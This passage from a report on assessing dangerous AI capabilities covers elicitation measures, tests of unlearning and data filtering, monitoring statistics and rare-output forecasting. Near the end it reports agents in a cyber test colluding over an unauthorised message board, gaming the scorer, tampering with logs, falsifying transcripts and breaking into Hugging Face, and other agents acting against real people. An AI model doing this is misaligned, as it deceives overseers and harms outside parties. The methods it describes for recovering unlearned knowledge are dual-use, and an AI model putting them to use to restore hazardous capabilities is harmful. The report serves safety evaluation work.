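In another, the model has to learn many separate facts, and knowing one doesn't help with the rest. Say there are 100 facts, each training example covers one at random, and learning a fact saves 10 bits whenever it comes up again. The first few examples surprise the model, but they hardly improve its test results because most test questions concern facts it hasn't seen. As it covers more facts, each example adds more to the EDL on average, until repeats become common and the average falls. The formula in the paper gives these values:

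| Training examples | One decisive example: total bits | Bits per example | 100 separate facts: total bits | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 179 | 3 | 0.02 | 534 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

After ten examples, the totals are almost the same, though the first model has mastered its task and the second still hasn't learned roughly 90 of the 100 facts. An assessor therefore has to look at the test results as well as the EDL, and repeat the training with different amounts of data. As the amount of data grows, bits per example should fall steadily if training draws out a skill, but rise at first if it teaches one.

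Learning an answer format can obscure this pattern. If every training answer begins "The answer is", the model learns the phrase within a few examples. Bits per example may then fall early, as if training were drawing out a skill, and rise only later when the model starts to learn the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

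### Tests on real models

*Bits That Count* (2026) looks for these two patterns in real models, using arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Drawing out a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Donoway and colleagues, who preview the experiments, say the patterns held in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple children's stories.

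In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured its training on a task that needed the skill. The task switched from the teaching pattern to the drawing-out pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference. As with the experiments on deliberately hidden skills, the researchers knew what the model had learned. In another check, they shuffled the training answers, and the EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing useful to learn.

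Donoway and colleagues also found that training to draw out a skill could fit about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of information into each trainable parameter before the results fell well short of full fine-tuning, while training to teach a skill could fit more than 1 bit. The limit for teaching is of the same order of magnitude as the 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found language models can store, in *Physics of Language Models*. Donoway and colleagues have no theory to explain either limit, so the same numbers may not apply to a very different model or task.

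### Slow training, mixed skills and harmless tasks

The result depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. Suppose the model in the four-example case learns more slowly, so that its losses are 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits, but reaches the same final test loss after more passes through the data. Its EDL doubles from 4 bits to 8, even though it started with the same knowledge. A badly chosen learning rate could therefore make a latent skill look as if training had taught it. Assessors need to use the same training procedure for all the models they compare, and it should be a good one. With only a few examples, the result can also vary a lot depending on which examples they pick.

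Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning and say that applying it to reinforcement learning will need further work. This gap is serious because Morris and colleagues got the smallest updates in their experiments from reinforcement learning.

Many real skills are partly latent and partly new. A model may be good at programming but know nothing about a particular industrial control system, so fine-tuning it to attack that system would draw out its programming ability and teach it about the system. *Bits That Count* identifies only whether drawing out or teaching predominates. An assessor could learn more by measuring the parts separately, with one set of tasks for programming and another for knowledge of the system.

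An average can also hide a rare but dangerous part of a skill. If training saves 5 bits on each question about a hazardous step, but only 2% of the test questions concern that step, the average saving is 0.1 bits per question. The model could then seem to have learned almost nothing, even if it had learned the one step an attacker was missing. Testing only the hazardous step would avoid this problem.

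The biggest uncertainty is whether the patterns hold for dangerous skills. The published tests mostly use harmless tasks, many with short answers that a researcher can easily check, and the largest model in the preview has 14 billion parameters. An attack on a network can succeed in many ways, so a model might have a high loss on one expert's written solution even though it could succeed with another. For such a task, a high EDL doesn't prove that the training taught the skill, because some of the bits may come from learning that expert's way of working.

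## Checking a claim that a capability has been removed

Developers sometimes claim that they have kept a dangerous capability out of a model or removed it after training. Researchers have tested such claims mostly on factual knowledge. Most methods for deleting knowledge from a trained model only hid it, and a few steps of fine-tuning brought it back. Leaving the material out of the training data worked better, but an attacker who has the missing texts can often teach the model what they contain for less than $100 in computing.

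### Never learned, removed and suppressed

A model never learned a capability if its developer filtered the relevant material out of the training data and the model did not pick up the capability from the rest. The capability has been removed if later training erased it, which researchers call unlearning. It is suppressed if the model still encodes it but no longer shows it in ordinary use.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the weights hold no clue to it. Had the answer been 1949, the weights would look the same apart from random variation. With *Y* for the answer, θ for the original weights and *U* for the unlearning procedure:

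```
I(U(θ); Y) = 0
```

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that never learned the date also meets this standard, so only the training records can show whether a model forgot a fact or never learned it. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker definition, under which knowledge counts as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay the same, even if light fine-tuning could bring some of it back. Erasure in this sense may be enough to stop someone who can only chat with the model, but not someone who can download the weights.

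| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Records of the filtering, and an otherwise identical model, trained on unfiltered data, that has the capability | The model shows the capability, a probe finds it, or very little training brings it out |
| Removed | Retraining on some of the deleted facts does not bring back the others | The other facts return |
| Suppressed | The capability returns with a prompt, a change to the internal activity or a few training steps | It stays away under strong versions of all three |

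### Retraining on some of the deleted facts

If an assessor retrains a model on the deleted facts and it then answers questions about them correctly, the retraining may simply have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing facts that reveal nothing about one another. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Correct answers about the facts left out of the retraining would mean that the model had still encoded them after unlearning.

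They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One trained the model to predict the forbidden facts badly while still predicting other text well. Another, called RMU, disrupted the model's internal activity on the forbidden subject, and the third trained it on wrong answers. The facts included dates of 20th-century events and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Each experiment used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The measure was:

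```
recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the untouched facts after retraining
                / original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining
```

For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 53%, or 79% of the original accuracy above chance. Harsher unlearning did not prevent recovery. In the test on dates, the facts still came back after RMU had damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

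Deeb and Roger also used randomly invented birthdays to check that retraining was not teaching the model the facts left out of it. A model that had never seen the birthdays was retrained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest. When a model was first fine-tuned on the birthdays and then made to unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. Knowledge added just before an experiment may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, so tests that use it can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

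Failing to recover the facts would not prove that they had been removed. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, retraining on some of them might not recover the rest. The test is also hard to apply to skills, because nobody can divide a skill like programming into hundreds of independent parts, retrain a model on some and be sure that this doesn't teach the others.

Probes can miss suppressed knowledge too. Deeb and Roger point out that probes perform poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although skilled prompting can still extract the information. In *A Lie Detector Test*, unlearning lowered the internal readout to the level for facts the model had never known, although light fine-tuning can restore some of the deleted facts. Testing only the outputs can miss knowledge that remains inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that the last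 stage of a model can stop expressing an answer while earlier stages still encode it.

Unlearned knowledge can sometimes be recovered without any retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested a model that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors. The model rarely produced the usual answer sentence any more, but when given the start of that sentence, it usually completed it with the right name. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) found that facts unlearned in one language often remained available in others. A single change to the model's internal activity while it ran recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

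### Attacks on prompts, activity and weights

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of recovering unlearned knowledge. It tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampering attacks changed the model's internal activity or its weights. The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing would score 25%, for the original model and the best version from each of four methods.

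| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting would have looked almost perfect to an assessor who tried only prompts. Fine-tuning with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps undid it, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the most resistant method, but the model's conversation score shows that TAR had badly damaged it. No developer would want to release a model that can barely write a sentence.

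Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering can predict how well an unfamiliar prompt attack will do. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two hostile fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much capability as the best of five prompt attacks. The team then tried a private prompt attack from AISI that most of its members had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. Tampering and prompt results together also predicted the worst-case prompt attack better than prompt results alone, with a correlation of 0.83 rather than 0.77 when each prediction used four attacks.

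A failed fine-tuning attack is therefore good evidence that prompts will fail too, but because of the five exceptions, its result isn't a strict upper bound on what prompts can achieve. The evidence is also narrower than the number of models suggests, because all 65 came from the same original model and most were snapshots taken at different stages of the same eight unlearning runs.

### An unlearning method that lasts longer

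Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. When a model processes text on the forbidden subject, most of the variation in its internal activity lies along a few directions. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activity along those directions, and retraining quickly changes it back. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that an attacker reverses along one direction is roughly:

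```
share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance along the direction × training steps)
```

Here *c* is a positive constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, reversing the same share of the change along it takes a hundred times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied unlearning to the low-variance directions.

One study used Deeb and Roger's test on the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, on which the original model scored 57.6%. An existing method lowered the score to 27.3%, but retraining brought it back to 55.8%. When the study's new technique and an earlier one called CIR were both added, the score after retraining was only 31.6%, and general knowledge hardly declined. Much of the improvement came from CIR, since the score after retraining was 37.2% with CIR alone added and 52.0% with only the new technique added.

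This is a large improvement since 2024. After the attack, the model had about a fifth of the original model's accuracy above chance, compared with nearly all of it when the existing method was used alone. But the result comes from one attack with a limited budget, on multiple-choice questions, and the formula implies that more training steps would reverse more of the change.

### Filtering the training data

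*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of filtering training data. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. A second version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier that could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

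Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a model can seem knowledgeable when it has only learned to take tests. To guard against this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

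The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times what the best unlearning methods in the study withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). If a model that never saw the material needs thousands of steps to learn it, a model that regains it in 16 steps, as in the attacks by Che and colleagues, almost certainly still had it.

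These models, as mentioned earlier, could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant text. In a test with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with a prompt containing the abstract. The researchers note that a model adds little if its user could find and read the same text anyway.

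The computing needed to undo the filter is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs cost about $50. The data may be harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 to create the WMDP questions and texts. The actor with $500 could pay for the computing but not for a dataset like that, so the verdict for this actor depends on whether somebody else has published one.

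Filtering whole documents out of the training data can discard much useful text, because unwanted passages often sit in otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points this out and filters individual tokens instead. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers the unwanted knowledge during training into a chosen set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. When some documents had the wrong labels, this method preserved more useful knowledge than filtering did. It also resisted hostile fine-tuning.

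*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with unlearning during the original training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Glarou and Jaggi then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, a model needed 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone and 2.09 million with their method, about 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training data, and every defence in the study failed within the attacker's budget.

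Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens here but resisted up to 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies measured different things. A model can quickly learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers, while answering questions about obscure findings requires many separate facts. A figure for resistance therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

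By itself, a developer's statement that it filtered the training data is weak evidence that a capability has been removed. OpenAI reduced the biology-related data in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, which is about as capable in general and had no such reduction, but gpt-oss did not do worse. They conclude that filtering was not an easy way to reduce the model's biology capability, though they add that attackers might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

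### Fine-tuning and probes on the same model

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) applied static and dynamic tests to the same filtered model. They introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and used it on Evo 2, an open-weight model that processes DNA sequences instead of text. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. The researchers tried to recover the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on viral sequences and, separately, by training probes on its internal activity.

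One task was to rank mutations of viral proteins by their effects. The researchers scored the ranking by its rank correlation with laboratory results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Another task was to predict how dangerous strains of a virus are to mice. The researchers tested this only with probes and scored it with an ordinary correlation.

| Task | Evo 2's own output | Probe, without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
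|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking mutations | 0.034 | 0.151 to 0.159 | 0.164, from the model's own output |
| Predicting danger to mice | Not measured | Up to 0.46 | About 5% higher, from a probe |

For mutations, the probe scored almost as high as the model did after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, which took about 29 hours on one H100 processor. Further fine-tuning hardly improved the probe's score. This suggests that much of the useful information was already in the model and that fine-tuning mainly helped it appear in the output. The probe and fine-tuning scores come from slightly different sets of mutations, so small differences between them mean little.

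A probe on Evo 2 can be used to exploit a remaining capability as well as to detect it. In the earlier experiments on factual knowledge, someone had to supply the right answer for the probe to pick out. The Evo 2 probes produce the prediction themselves, so anyone with the model's weights and some labelled data can use them. The mutation probe was trained on 5,600 labelled examples, and the other on only 37.

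Fine-tuning also made the model better at predicting viral DNA. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, it predicted a species missing from the fine-tuning data about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. The improvement was less reliable for more distant relatives. When the researchers left out a whole genus, the group one level above species, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement in one of two cases.

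It is less clear that the model had learned something specific about viruses. The researchers ran the same probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, and Evo 2 scored 53% higher on mutations and 77% higher on danger to mice, so the probes do not work equally well on any large network. But Evo 2's ability could come from general knowledge of genetics, which no filter for viruses would remove. If closely related strains appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe for danger to mice could also have succeeded partly by recognising relatives.

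The recovered predictions are too weak to be much practical use. With a rank correlation of 0.16 and scores that roughly follow a bell curve, the model would pick the higher-scoring of two mutations about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 0.46 correlation is stronger, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between strains and covers just one kind of virus. Wei and colleagues call the mutation correlation modest and say their findings don't show a real-world threat. Scale AI, where several of them worked, likewise describes the predictions as too unreliable to weaponise easily. Evo 2's filter failed to keep the information out, but the predictions recovered in the tests fall well short of a dangerous capability.

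Wei and colleagues had no version of Evo 2 trained on the viruses left out of its training data, so they compared it with ESM-2, a protein model that scores about the same as the probe but differs from Evo 2 in many ways besides its training data. A year later, Maiwald and colleagues added the missing control by training protein models with the ESM-2 design on the same data with and without viruses. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering out viruses lowered the average correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and left the correlation on non-viral ones almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on viral proteins restored the lost performance for at most $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect much larger models better.

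Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered model using only permitted data (laboratory results for non-viral proteins), and its viral score rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any such fine-tuning. An assessor who tests a filtered model only by fine-tuning it on the forbidden data could miss this way of recovering the capability.

### What a sound removal claim includes

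To make a sound claim, a developer has to state whether the model never learned the capability, lost it or merely stopped showing it, and which actors the claim covers. Suppressing the capability may be enough for a chat service if strong prompt attacks fail to elicit it. For open weights, the developer also has to show how much training, data and money it takes to restore the capability.

Checking the claim requires a comparison model. For filtering, this is an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Few developers will train a second full-size model just for this, but they can train pairs of smaller ones and report how the difference changes with size. For unlearning, the developer should run the same attack on the unlearned model, the original model and, if possible, a model that never learned the material. If the unlearned model regains the capability much faster than the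 one that never had it, or from far fewer bits of information, the capability was still there.

The attacks should include other question formats and languages, changes to the model's internal activity, and both harmless and hostile fine-tuning. The developer should try many fine-tuning settings, since Deeb and Roger broke a method designed to resist fine-tuning by searching through many learning rates and training lengths. To check whether factual knowledge has been removed, the developer should retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the others. The developer should also try supplying the missing information in the prompt, both alone and combined with fine-tuning, since the combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

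The report should give scores before and after each attack, the score expected from guessing, and the damage to the model's other abilities. It should list the cost of data separately from the cost of computing, because one may be thousands of times the other. The model should be tested again after any later training, since even harmless fine-tuning can undo unlearning.

For a skill such as breaking into networks, the developer would also need to run the whole-task tests described earlier, because none of these studies tested whether a model could still carry out a long attack after its developer had removed the relevant knowledge.

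## What monitoring of real use can show

Tests estimate what people could do with a model, while monitoring records actual use. One confirmed case of misuse proves that somebody with a certain level of access and budget reached the capability. Finding no misuse is much weaker evidence that nobody can reach it, because even if a developer finds no incidents in a million conversations, there could still be thousands in the next billion. The developer also can't monitor copies of an open-weight model.

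A capability can stay reachable for years before anyone uses it, so an assessor has to ask separately whether anyone can reach it and whether anyone has done so.

### What developers can observe

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can use classifiers, which are separate models that flag dangerous prompts and answers. It can also run probes, trained much like those described earlier, on the model's live activity. Probes need little extra computation because they use numbers the model has already computed. Investigators can then examine everything a flagged account has done, since ten questions that each look harmless may together reveal a plan.

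OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the agents that the company uses internally. Probes form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates further, an automated investigation and finally human responders. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

Developers need several layers of monitoring because dangerous conversations are rare. If 1,000 in a billion conversations are dangerous, a probe that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 900 dangerous conversations and about a million harmless ones. If a slower reviewer then keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, investigators receive 810 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. They can handle that many, but the second layer raises the number of missed cases from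 100 to 190.

Some use is hard to observe even on a company's own service. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to measure how often OpenAI's models misbehave. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. OpenAI may check that traffic in other ways, but the published rates don't cover it. A user can also spread a project across several companies' services, so that each company sees only part of it. No company sees what the user does away from the computer.

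Copies of open-weight models are the largest gap in monitoring, because they run on other people's machines and send nothing back to the developer. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Once an open model can do the same job, finding no misuse on a closed service is weak evidence that nobody is using the capability, because a careful attacker would choose the unmonitored one.

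### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each conversation has the same chance *p* of producing a dangerous event, independently of the others, and the monitor catches every event. The chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05     so     p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a million conversations without an event, the true rate could be as high as 3 in a million, or 3,000 in a billion.

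If the monitor catches only a share *d* of events, the chance of a recorded event in each conversation is *p* × *d*, and the bound becomes 3/(*nd*):

| Share of events the monitor catches | Upper bound after a clean million | Possible events in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 50% | 6 in a million | 6,000 |
| 10% | 30 in a million | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300 in a million | 300,000 |

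An absence of alerts gives no information about *d*, because a monitor that misses every attack also raises no alerts. Developers have to estimate *d* by planting simulated attacks and counting how many the monitor finds. As with positive controls for fine-tuning, the estimate is only as good as the planted cases are similar to real ones.

Counting conversations can overstate how much evidence monitoring provides. If a million conversations come from 20,000 people, and the risk depends mostly on who is asking, the sample is closer to 20,000 independent cases than to a million.

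Most users never try to do anything dangerous, and their conversations provide no evidence about what would happen if they did. If only one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt, a million conversations contain about ten attempts. If all ten fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 26%. If the monitor catches only half the successes and detects none, the rate could be as high as 52%. A company could therefore detect no successes in a million conversations even though its model helps in about half of serious attempts. Judging whether a capability can be reached requires the success rate per attempt, but developers can rarely count the attempts.

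The bound also assumes that future use will resemble past use. If somebody publishes a new way past the safeguards, the old record no longer applies.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

The 3/*n* rule uses only whether each answer was dangerous. A developer can learn more from the same number of queries by measuring how likely each query was to produce a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability. A query that has produced only refusals may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the difference matters when millions of people use the model.

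Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries *n* grows:

```
−log(−log(highest probability)) ≈ a + b × log(n)
```

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest values in a small test, then extend the line to a larger *n*. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent of the probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the developer has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others:

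| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10^−2.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 10^−1.8 |

The exponent shrinks by a third at each step. A thousand queries would probably have produced no dangerous answer, but among 100,000 queries, the one most likely to produce a dangerous answer is forecast to do so about once in 60 tries.

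Many queries that are each unlikely to produce a dangerous answer can together be as dangerous as a single query that is likely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the repeated-attempts formula gives a 63% chance of at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the average error for the single worst query was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Underestimating is usually the worse mistake in a safety forecast, and the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler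 method that assumed a bell curve.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. In a smaller experiment they sampled full answers and looked for a key word, and the forecasts were still accurate. Neither measure shows that the instructions would work. The queries in the small and large samples also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. The largest forecasts covered 500,000 queries, far fewer than a popular service handles in a day.

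The method could also improve monitoring. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which would show the model getting closer to a dangerous answer before it gives one.

### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried a harder version of the problem, with events as rare as one in a billion. They chose an output token that a very small model almost never produces and asked how often random inputs of a given type would make that token the model's first choice. They found the true rates by running the model on more than 4 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling with so few runs would almost always find no such inputs.

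Their most successful approach was importance sampling. The program searches for inputs that favour the rare output, samples more of those, and then corrects for having done so:

```
estimate = average of (1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0)
           × (normal chance of the input / chance under the altered sampling)
```

Suppose an output occurs only with inputs that the program has made 100,000 times more common than normal. If it appears in 1 in 100 runs, its normal probability is 1 in 10 million.

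This works only if the search finds an input that produces the output. If it finds none, the estimate is zero, which is falsely reassuring in the same way as an incomplete call graph. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need such an input. It records the model's activity just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and combines the first part of one record with the second part of another. This turns 65,536 records into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of them would produce the rare token. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

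*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced that assumption with a series of steps. The method estimates how often the model's activity gets part of the way to the rare output, then how often it gets further from there, and multiplies the results. Six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, for example, give an overall chance of one in a million. The new method was often more accurate than the older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could still do better, because it tends to overestimate. An assessor looking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer that bias.

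Both studies used models with at most four layers and single-token outputs, so neither comes close to estimating the chance of a successful cyberattack. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to full answers from ordinary chat models. The method alters each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

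Checking one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives when sampled repeatedly. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but after 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Another language model classified the answers as harmful, so they weren't necessarily correct or useful. Even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is a good reason not to rely on an estimate for one wording.

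### Known and likely exploited vulnerabilities

Software security teams already keep separate records of which flaws exist and which ones attackers have used. Known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) lists contain flaws with evidence of a real attack. According to Cyber Security News' *NIST Proposes Security Metric to Determine Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities, while organisations typically repair 16% a month. Knowing which flaws attackers use helps organisations repair those first.

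A flaw's absence from such a list may mean only that nobody noticed the attack. In May 2025 the US standards agency NIST therefore published a way to estimate which flaws attackers have probably used already. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, start from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits* explains, typically predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The new metric combines a flaw's past scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on:

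```
chance of past exploitation ≈ 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)
```

A flaw given only a 2% chance of being exploited in each of 24 successive periods has a 38% chance of having been exploited at least once. Adding up these chances across flaws also helps check whether KEV lists are complete. If 1,000 flaws each have a 10% chance, attackers have probably exploited about 100 of them, so a list with only 60 is likely to be incomplete. Mell and Spring note that they need industry data to measure how well the metric performs.

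AI developers could use the same categories of "known", "likely" and "no evidence", but they would struggle to estimate likelihood the way EPSS does. EPSS draws on records of many attacks on many separate flaws. There are far fewer confirmed cases of people using an AI model's dangerous capabilities, and the odds of such use change with each new model.

### The record of misuse

Developers and outside groups have documented serious cases of misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. The case showed that a well-resourced attacker could reach at least the skills used in that campaign through a monitored commercial service.

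The evidence on terrorism is harder to interpret. By 2026, a counter-terrorism organisation had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in its incident tracker in which an AI system had served as an operational assistant. It linked these cases, which involved at least 11 different tools, to more than 70 deaths. The count shows that terrorists use AI, but not how much difference it made, because people may ask a model for help with tasks they could have done anyway. To establish that a hazardous capability was reached, investigators would have to know what the model supplied and whether it was correct.

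The count is probably lower than actual use. Arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, with older models, and many cases never lead to a charge. The people who get caught may also be the least careful, so the record could understate what skilled attackers do.

### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, with no malicious user directing them. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

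Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's figures of more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents taking part in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked.

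Tests modelled on human adversaries can miss this route, because the agents took it after only an ordinary instruction to do well on a test. The case is limited evidence about everyday use, since the agents were already working on hacking tasks and had a lot of computing time. But it does show that they could carry out a coordinated attack on a real company.

The investigators of the incident also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were falsified. A monitor that relies on an agent's own records can miss events if the agent has altered those records, so developers need logs that agents can't change.

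AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that gave agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluation work.

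### Models that recognise tests

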